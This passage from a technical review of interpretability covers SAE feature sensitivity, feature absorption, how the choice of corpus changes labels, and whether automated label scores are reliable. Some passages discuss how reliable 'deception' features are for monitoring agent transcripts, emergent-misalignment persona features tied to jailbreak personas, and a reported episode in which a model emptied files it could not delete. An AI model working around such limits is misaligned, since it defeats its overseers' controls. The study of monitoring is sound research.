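| Imitations written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The raters judged only one of the 62 failed imitations to be unrelated to the examples. With so few texts, the 4-point gap between the first two rows has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true gap could be much larger or zero. But even if we discard the 21% of failed imitations that weren't "indistinguishable", the results change little. A feature active on five of its ten texts would have a sensitivity of about 0.56 instead of 0.5, and one active on two would have 0.24 instead of 0.2.

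If GPT-4.1-mini had copied its examples word for word, the features would have looked more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each pair of passages shared. It was five or more tokens long in 3.1% of pairs containing an imitation and an original example, compared with 3.7% of pairs containing two original examples, so long copied passages can't explain the high scores.

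### How many features miss their own concept

Most features did well, but about 6% of those with good labels were active on half or fewer of their new texts. Sensitivity and interpretability were weakly correlated (0.24). Some sensitive features also got poor interpretability scores, but Tian and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise in the automated scoring.

Ten texts per feature is a small sample, so some of these 82 features may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features with good labels had a true sensitivity of 80%, we would expect about 44 of them to score 0.5 or less. But almost none would score 0.2 or less, so the 23 that did are much stronger evidence that some features with good labels miss most of their concept.

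The study also covers only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from an SAE with about a million, because the rest failed the filter described earlier. Features that weren't reliably active on shortened examples may respond to something earlier in the text, and keeping them would have made it impossible to tell poor sensitivity from the effect of missing context. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features, so the 6% figure should not be applied to the whole SAE.

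Low sensitivity matters most to someone who treats an inactive feature as a sign that the concept is absent. Suppose 1% of inputs show a concept, and a feature for it is never active on anything else. The chance that the concept is present when the feature is inactive is

P(C | inactive) = P(C) × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − P(active))

| Sensitivity | Chance that the concept is present although the feature is inactive |
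|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.8% |

At a sensitivity of 20%, learning that the feature is inactive lowers the chance that the concept is present only from 1% to 0.8%. The feature's predictive value is 100% in all three rows, and its top examples could be the same in each.

### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Tian and colleagues describe, citing Chanin and others. It can occur when one concept is a special case of another. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead, an arrangement that the SAE's training rewards.

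For example, suppose the network represents "begins with 'sta'" and "is the word 'state'" by perpendicular directions p and q, each of length 1. On "station", the relevant part of the network's activations is p. On "state", it is p + q, because the word has both properties.

An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. On "state", both would be active at 1, for a total activation of 2. But it could also give "state" its own feature in the direction (p + q)/√2. That feature alone can rebuild p + q with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, while the "sta" feature stays at zero. Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but training favours the second because it penalises total activation.

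| Word | Separate features: "sta" | Separate features: "state" | Absorption: "sta" | Absorption: "state" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "station" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "state" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Total over the 5,000 words | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 2,121 |

Over the whole corpus, absorption reduces the total activation from 6,500 to about 5,621, or by 14%. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by subtracting the special case. If the "sta" feature uses the weights p − q with no offset, its activation is (p − q) · p = 1 on "station" and (p − q) · (p + q) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "state".

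The network's activations still contain the information that "state" begins with "sta", since multiplying them by p gives 1 for both words. In the SAE, that information is now part of the "state" feature, whose label would probably mention only the word. Someone who looked only at the "sta" feature would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letters of "state".

Researchers can use Ragin's approach to negative cases to look for absorption. When a case has the conditions for an outcome but the outcome doesn't occur, Ragin asks what happened instead. In a country with severe IMF conditions and no protest, the answer might be martial law. When an input fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, the researcher can check which other features are active. Absorption is a likely explanation if one of them represents a special case of the label and has a decoder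 direction similar to the inactive feature's. In the example, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71. If no such feature is active, the label may be too broad.

It isn't clear how much of the low sensitivity is due to absorption. Tian and colleagues measured how similar each feature's decoder direction was to that of its nearest neighbour. If absorption were the main cause, one might expect features with closer neighbours to be less sensitive, but they were slightly more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.06. This is weak evidence against absorption, because the general and the specific feature can be each other's nearest neighbours and only the general one loses sensitivity, so the two could cancel out in the correlation.

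### Why wider SAEs can be less sensitive

Tian and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths (numbers of features). Average sensitivity fell as width increased, both in large SAEs with 65,000 to a million features and across seven SAE variants.

Absorption would produce this pattern. If an SAE has room for only one feature for 5,000 words beginning with "sta", that feature will be active on all of them, so its sensitivity will be 100%. If the SAE also has room for a feature for "state", which accounts for 1,500 of the words, the general feature can stop activating on those, and its sensitivity can fall to 70%. If "start" accounts for another 1,000 and gets its own feature, the general feature's sensitivity can fall to 50%. The average over all the features then falls from 100% to 85% and then to 83%, even though the specific features are perfectly sensitive.

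Other explanations are possible, and the filter complicates the comparison because it removed 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. The averages for the widest SAEs therefore cover a smaller share of their features, which may also be simpler. If simpler features are also more sensitive, the real decline is steeper than the measured one.

This makes widening an SAE a less attractive fix for features that combine several concepts. Splitting nuclear weapons and troops into separate features should raise the predictive value of each label, and earlier work cited by Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs have more interpretable features and reconstruct the model's activations more accurately. But a separate feature for nuclear weapons could also stop a general feature for international conflict from activating on passages about them. The general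 feature's top examples would still all be about conflict, so they wouldn't show that it had stopped responding to the most dangerous kind.

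## How the choice of corpus changes the answer

A top-k set depends on the corpus it is drawn from. If the corpus never mentioned nuclear weapons, the news feature that responds most strongly to them would probably have passages about troops at the top, and a reader would label it "troops" or "war".

The invented component whose activation is 3C + 2S (3 for text about weapons, plus 2 for headline style) can get three labels in this way.

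| Corpus | Highest-ranking passages | Activation | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News archive | Headlines about weapons | 5 | "headlines about weapons" |
| Military history forum, without headlines | Posts about weapons | 3 | "weapons" |
| Cookery magazine | Headlines above recipes | 2 | "recipe titles" |

Each label fits everything in its own top 20, and the component follows the same formula throughout. "Recipe titles" is still a poor label, because a headline about football would also score 2.

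### One neuron in three corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration with a real network in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a marker placed before the first word. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the whole sentence. The team treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron.

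The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

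To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether at least three shared a pattern. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, with random weights), and the rest were ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranking or random.

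| | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. A neuron with one consistent meaning would have shown only one. Part of the excess may come from the annotators, one of whom recorded 1.6 patterns per set while another recorded only 0.56.

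### What the random directions show

Annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as for neurons, and the patterns covered as many sentences, even though nobody would expect a random direction to represent song titles. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.82, or about 1.

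The patterns are real, though, since they were nearly six times as common in top-ten sets as among random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The neighbourhood furthest along a given direction therefore changes with the corpus.

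A few unusual sentences made the illusion worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted with the furthest 10% of questions removed.

The control doesn't show that neurons in BERT represent nothing, since a neuron could track a concept across most of its range while its top ten sentences share something else. The sample was also small and covered one layer of one model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

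### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might organise a concept. A global concept becomes more common along a particular direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region one corpus occupies. A local concept forms a cluster of similar sentences, but no direction consistently leads to more of it. A top-ten set can look the same in all three cases.

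Telling them apart requires looking at the rest of the activation range. For each neuron, one study divided a corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Two of the 120 possible orderings are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

Between 23% and 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed a trend in any single corpus, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. Dataset-level directions therefore seem far more common than global ones. Requiring a trend in every corpus probably excludes some global concepts, because noise in one corpus can hide a weak trend. The trends that meet this requirement are unlikely to be accidents, since about 1.6% of all pairs had a trend in the same direction in every corpus, whereas only an eighth of the 1.9% would do so if the trends were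 unrelated. The tokens with the most trends were mainly quotation marks and everyday words such as "can", "is" and "was", which suggests that many of these directions reflect grammar or style more than subject matter.

### The frame of comparison

Political scientists face a similar choice when they decide which countries to compare. Collier and Mahoney use Alan Garfinkel's idea of a contrast space, the set of alternatives that gives a question its meaning. Someone who asks why South Korea grew fast is asking why it grew fast instead of slowly, so the comparison has to include countries that grew slowly.

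The corpus sets a component's contrast space, the inputs across which its activity is compared. In a corpus of Quora questions, a label for neuron 221 explains why it is more active on some questions than on others. If the neuron responded to questions in general, nobody could discover that from this corpus, because every sentence in it is a question. A corpus can also select on the outcome indirectly, just as Geddes found that choosing East Asian countries meant choosing fast-growing ones.

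A wider corpus solves the problem for the component with activation 3C + 2S. Its formula is the same for every corpus, so a researcher who uses a mixture of news, forum posts and recipes and looks below the top 20 examples will find all the cases needed to separate subject from style.

Widening the comparison has a drawback when the causes differ between contexts, which Collier and Mahoney call causal heterogeneity. They think it unrealistic to expect researchers who compare a few cases closely to include contexts where the causes may differ, even if leaving them out introduces some selection bias. They defend Skocpol against Geddes on these grounds. Geddes tested Skocpol's theory of revolution on cases that included Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952, but Skocpol had explicitly excluded both and limited her theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies.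 Different results in Latin America could simply mean that revolutions there had different causes.

Only people who limit their claims can use this defence. Collier and Mahoney don't extend it to Porter's study of competitive nations, because Porter claimed that his findings applied much more widely. Labels for components are usually broad in the same way. The label "song titles" isn't limited to Quora, and most people who look up a label will apply it to whatever text they have.

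Merging corpora can also hide differences between them. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of corpora. For the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one of them. If the merged examples come from several contexts, the reader may choose a label vague enough to cover them all, which political scientists call conceptual stretching.

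Collier and Mahoney observe that a complex regression model can sometimes handle different causes in different groups. Researchers who study components can use a simpler method, which is to keep a separate top-k set for each corpus, compare the activations, and report where the labels differ.

### Features that change meaning with the context

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* includes some frequently active SAE features from Gemma 2 2B that may have no single label. These features often stay active over long stretches of text, and they come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

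Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the first of these features repeatedly, each time from five examples. When all five came from one text, the labels were precise, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or of trauma in children. When they came from different texts, the labels were as vague as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

This contrast is weak evidence by itself. The paper acknowledges that even a feature with a fixed meaning could get an overly specific label, because five excerpts from an article about a band will all mention the band. A steering experiment provides better evidence. The researchers gave the model a text, pushed its activations towards one feature of a pair, and asked a language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came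 from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features may therefore act as slots for whatever the current topic is, though the experiment can't rule out that they represent some abstract property nobody has managed to describe.

A direction can even reverse its apparent meaning within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They fitted it to yes/no questions, each with its correct and its incorrect answer, so they did not select on the outcome. For a set of questions q, they then calculated

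margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

where φ is the score along the direction. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a few examples, made the margin negative. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day prompts included, but this didn't make it reliable in other contexts. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the margin turned negative for questions on that topic but stayed positive for general science questions. The same happened after a conversation in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The model's own accuracy on questions related to this second conversation fell from 78% to 0%, so the direction may track what fits the role the model is playing instead of what is true.

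Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and did not establish what causes the shift. Still, their result extends the problem with BERT, because the shift happens within a single input and a sample with both positive and negative cases did not prevent it. They also warn against assuming that SAE features keep a constant meaning over a long context.

### Do labels transfer?

Serbian offers an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the sets of SAE features that the same content activates in different languages, scripts and wordings. On average, the features active in both versions made up 39% of those active in either, compared with 13% for a random baseline. Many features therefore respond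 to meaning across languages.

The features' labels transferred less well. Features with labels about meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A difference in meaning can't explain the gap between the scripts. Karne suggests that the labels reflect how the features behave on the languages and scripts most common in the model's training.

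*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a related problem in labels drawn from top examples. On average, the labels covered only 64% of the examples that activated the features, because they mostly described the top examples, which came from one or a few languages.

Some concepts take such different forms that a researcher may need a different feature for each task. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best features they found using one set of reading questions were right about 80% of the time on those questions. Some of these also worked on equations with an undefined variable, but they did badly on a set of yes/no questions. An earlier layer had good features for the yes/no questions,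 the equations and questions about celebrities, but they weren't the ones found using the reading questions, so "answerability" would have been too broad a label for any of these features.

Moving from web text to chat can merge labels as well as split them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect car advice, can make it malicious on unrelated topics. They first found SAE features that became more active after such training and changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. They then read the features' top examples from web text and chat logs.

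| Feature | Top examples in web text | Top examples in chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Speech by morally questionable characters | Attempts to bypass safety rules by giving the model a persona |
| 89 | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |
| 31 | Sarcasm in reported speech | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |
| 55 | Sarcasm by fictional characters | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |

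Both corpora were useful. The chat logs linked feature 10 to something users do to an assistant, which is only hinted at in the quotations from fictional villains. But someone who read only the chat logs would have given the other three features the same label, although their directions differ and steering with them has different effects. For example, steering with feature 31 makes the model give more incorrect answers, while feature 55 has the strongest effect on how often it gives absurd ones.

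Here the change of examples seems to reveal something about the features themselves, because steering GPT-4o with feature 10 makes it answer like a comically evil character, which fits both the villains and the personas. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) later found features with similar effects in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

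### The right population for a deployed model

The right corpus depends on the purpose. Someone who asks what a model learned from its training data should rank examples from that data. Using a feature to monitor a deployed model requires inputs like those the monitor will receive, which may include long conversations, code and records of an AI agent using tools.

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on 0.01% of tokens in web text, and 90% of those tokens involve deception. In agent transcripts it is active on 0.1% of tokens, of which only 10% do. If w_k is the share of all tokens that come from source k, a_k the share of that source's tokens on which the feature is active, and p_k the predictive value there, the predictive value overall is

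Σ w_k a_k p_k / Σ w_k a_k

In a labelling corpus with 95% web text and 5% transcripts, this comes to 62%. In a deployment with 20% web text and 80% transcripts, it falls to 12%, although neither the feature nor the label has changed. If the strongest activations all come from web text, the top 20 will look equally convincing in both cases.

Companies already apply labels to such transcripts. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that searched records of the model's post-training using SAE features for concepts such as deception and distress. In one flagged episode, a feature for guilt or shame was active as the model emptied files that it could not delete. If that label came from stories about people who feel guilty, one would still have to check what the feature responds to in file operations. *Beyond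 the Black Box* presents its labels more cautiously, "not as definitive names".

Deployment inputs are hard to sample in advance, because users keep finding new uses and an agent's transcript depends partly on what the agent does. For long conversations, researchers may be able to test labels on existing logs. Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying a conversation produced by another model changed Gemma's representations in much the same way as a conversation with Gemma itself.

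### Specialised or mislabelled?

A component that gets different labels in different corpora may be specialised. On this view, a dataset-level concept is as real as a global one, and the only mistake is to publish its label without saying which data it applies to. The features that Heindrich and colleagues found for separate kinds of unanswerable question fit this view well.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features whose labels were too broad. Neuronpedia described one as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to match that description did not activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The other was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs but turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The second label was less accurate than the first, which at least named the right field.

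When a feature's label changes from one corpus to another, moving material between the corpora can help explain why. Suppose a feature's top examples are apologies in customer-service chats and error messages in agent transcripts. A researcher could put apologies into the transcripts and error messages into the chats, then compare the activations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of text activate the feature strongly in both settings | The feature responds to both everywhere, perhaps as reports that something went wrong, and each corpus happened to contain mostly one kind |
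| Apologies activate it only in chats, and error messages only in transcripts | Its meaning depends on the context, so each label needs to state its setting |
| Apologies activate it strongly in chats, and everything in transcripts activates it weakly | It is specialised for chats, and "error messages" describes a weak response |
| Fresh apologies and error messages do not activate it even in their original settings | The labels are wrong, or they leave out a condition that the original examples shared |

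Replacing one passage with another usually changes the length and wording too, so a single failure is weak evidence. Transliterating Serbian between Cyrillic and Latin script avoids most of this problem, but few concepts allow such an exact swap.

Two further checks guard against patterns that come only from the corpus. First, the label should predict activations on new text from the same corpus, including text with mid-range activations, and should do so better than labels made the same way for random directions. Second, steering in both settings shows whether the feature has the same effect in each. Lampinen and colleagues found that even within one conversation, the same push along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points.

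## How scoring methods repeat the selection

Most automated pipelines test whether a label predicts activations on text that the labeller never saw. A language model reads the label and guesses how the component behaves on a few texts, and the pipeline scores the label by how close the guesses are. The score depends heavily on which texts the researchers choose. Many researchers choose mostly texts from the top of the activation range, where the labeller's examples also came from, so a label that is wrong because the labeller read only the strongest examples can still score well.

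### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the simulation score in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads a label and a text excerpt, then predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Paulo and colleagues designed cheaper scores for SAE features, including detection and fuzzing. Both ask for yes-or-no answers instead of numbers.

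| Score | What the language model does with the label | Texts it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | Usually a few top excerpts and a few random ones |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | Activating and inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature | Passages with correct and incorrect marks |

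Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. A label that names the right word but not the context it has to appear in may score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the word is common.

Two studies can also compute the same score on very different texts. To compute the detection score, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses a feature's ten strongest passages and ten random inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages and 100 activating ones, ten from each decile of the activation range. In their test, labels written from top examples produced fewer false positives than labels written from the whole range, but more false negatives, particularly on weakly activating passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that they would not have seen this if they had scored the labels only on the strongest passages.

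### Five top excerpts and five random ones

The OpenAI team usually calculated the simulation score on five excerpts with top activations and five random excerpts, a method known as top-and-random sampling. The random excerpts should expose labels that are too broad, because the correlation falls if GPT-4 predicts activation where there is none. But five random excerpts are unlikely to include a rare concept.

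Huang and colleagues use the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". All five top excerpts contain "2000", so the label fits them perfectly. The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^5

which is about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is 0.5%, and a researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts to raise it to 95%. In the other 99.5% of samples, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores one of the two years it names.

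A label might still pass even if the random sample happens to include a counterexample. Suppose we count each excerpt as either active or inactive, and one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". The correlation then falls from 1 to 0.82. The OpenAI team took a score above 0.8 to mean that, by GPT-4's assessment, the label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, so this label would still qualify.

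In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI raised a similar objection. The label "stop" can score highly for a feature that activates only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific.

Taking all the excerpts at random wouldn't solve the problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample would probably contain neither, so a language model that always predicted "inactive" would be right every time, regardless of the label.

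### The audit of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues checked how accurate highly scored labels were. About 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6% of those with labels, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The researchers picked 300 of these neurons at random and tested each label in both directions.

To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence using each one. To measure predictive value, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label. They checked the results by hand, found that more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

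On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that fitted their labels (sensitivity 0.64), and half of the texts that activated them didn't fit (predictive value 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

Weak activations probably explain only a small part of the errors. The audit counts any activation above zero, while the labels describe strong activations, but Huang and colleagues partly addressed this mismatch by also fitting a threshold for each neuron. This raised the average F1 score only from 0.56 to 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and predictive value, so it is low if either is low.

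Among these 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. Someone choosing between labels that scored 0.85 and 0.95 in simulation would therefore learn almost nothing from the scores about which was more accurate. However, Huang and colleagues had selected only labels that scored 0.8 or more, and excluding lower scores weakens the correlation. The simulation score may still separate good labels from the many that scored far lower.

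### Two sanity tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. In their example of a neuron that is active on pets, the right label, "pet", had the same predictive value as "animal" and the same sensitivity as "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) is a better score because it penalises both mistakes. It divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and show the concept by the number that do at least one of the two. The result is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

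They turned the example into two general tests. Each starts with a neuron, its correct concept and a record in which the inputs that show the concept are marked. In the missing-labels test, they unmark a random half of those inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they mark other inputs at random until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

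Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 scores, using neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. Five scores passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting the averages
- F1
- IoU
- AUPRC, which summarises predictive value and sensitivity over a range of thresholds.

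Eleven scores failed, most of them because the concepts were rare, and two were borderline. Suppose a component is active on 100 passages in a million and the right label fits exactly those 100. We can then calculate each score after removing the concept from 50 of those passages or adding it to 100 others.

| Score | Right label | Half the concept's passages missing | Twice as many passages |
|---|---|---|---|
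| Predictive value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation over all passages | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation over 25 top and 25 random passages | 1 | about 0.58 | almost always 1 |

Irrelevant passages keep accuracy high whatever the label. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive passages, has the same weakness when a label is too broad. For example, 100 mistakes among 999,900 inactive passages barely lower the score.

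The last two rows apply the same formula to different samples. A sample of 25 random passages has a 0.25% chance of including any of the 100 wrongly added passages. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran the extra-labels test on real neurons, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with even sampling, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. They suggest that this explains why Huang and colleagues found such low accuracy among labels with high simulation scores.

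Detection can fail in the same way. If a researcher uses equal numbers of activating and inactive passages and chooses the inactive ones at random, the share of correct answers estimates balanced accuracy. That is why the label "legal documents" scored 97.5% for the bankruptcy component until hard negatives replaced the random ones.

Testing a label on new texts written to fit it tends to cause the opposite error. Researchers often compare the component's activations on these texts with those on an existing corpus, and treat everything in the corpus as lacking the concept. Some corpus passages do contain the concept but are left unmarked. These studies therefore tend to use scores that unmarked passages barely affect, but such scores also fail to penalise labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of test, as Huang and colleagues did by measuring sensitivity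 on generated sentences and predictive value on a corpus.

A score can pass the sanity tests and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, which each stand for one category. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives about 0. Correlation had the highest result, 0.88, but with top-and-random sampling it reached only 0.66, about the same as predictive value at 0.67. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this comparison.

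### Scoring the same feature again

A score should also give similar results when someone repeats the measurement. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. The scores include simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high if the passages that show the labelled concept are the ones that activate the feature most.

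The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four corpora, two language models to write the labels, and three paraphrases of each label. They also drew ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest, wrote and scored a label, and repeated this five times. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

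The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time. It is about 0 if a feature's scores differ from each other as much as they differ from other features' scores. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values under 0.5 usually count as poor. Each cell below shows the Pythia-160M figure, then the Apertus-8B figure.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
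| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw from the top 100 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Some variation between corpora is legitimate, because a feature may be specialised for one kind of text. That can't explain the variation in the second row, where every draw comes from the same 100 passages. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. Simulation scores were much more stable when the researchers only reworded the label and kept the same test passages, so the choice of passages seems to matter far more than the wording.

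An ICC near zero can occur because the scores are very noisy or because the features hardly differ in how well a label can describe them. Either way, the scores can't reliably pick out the best-labelled features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as little as expected by chance. Two random sets of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 on average.

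Averages can hide this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though the ICC was only 0.15. Comparing labels doesn't reveal it either, because labels from different draws stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends that researchers repeat their scoring on several random draws and report:

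- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how they selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the model that wrote the labels
- at least one measure of stability.

This would make studies easier to compare, but the list omits how researchers chose the inactive passages, which can determine whether a broad label passes. It also omits the scoring model, which the experiments kept fixed. A score can also be stable without being accurate. The label "year 2000 and 2001" would get a perfect score on nearly every draw, so it would look accurate and reliable.

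### A label that lists every concept

Researchers often use a high score as evidence that an SAE feature represents a single concept. Zhang and Wang argue that the scores can't show this. Suppose a feature responds to five unrelated concepts and its label lists all five. A language model can use the label to predict the feature's activations very well, so the feature may score as highly as one that responds to a single concept.

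Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A label naming all four would be accurate and would deserve a high score, but that score would not show that the neuron has one meaning. If the neuron's top excerpts were all Korean, the label "Korean text" could also get a high score from top-and-random sampling, and the neuron would wrongly appear to have one meaning.

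Zhang and Wang limited labels to 15 words to make it harder to list unrelated concepts. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean" is only six words long. They also replaced yes-or-no questions with a ranking task, in which a language model uses the label to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. To compare the methods, they wrote two descriptions of each of 80 synthetic features, one correct and one that swapped the strong and middling activations. The correct description scored higher on the ranking task for all 80 features. With scoring methods that only distinguish active from inactive texts, it scored higher for at most 22, because both descriptions agree about which texts are active.

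### When a cheap score is enough

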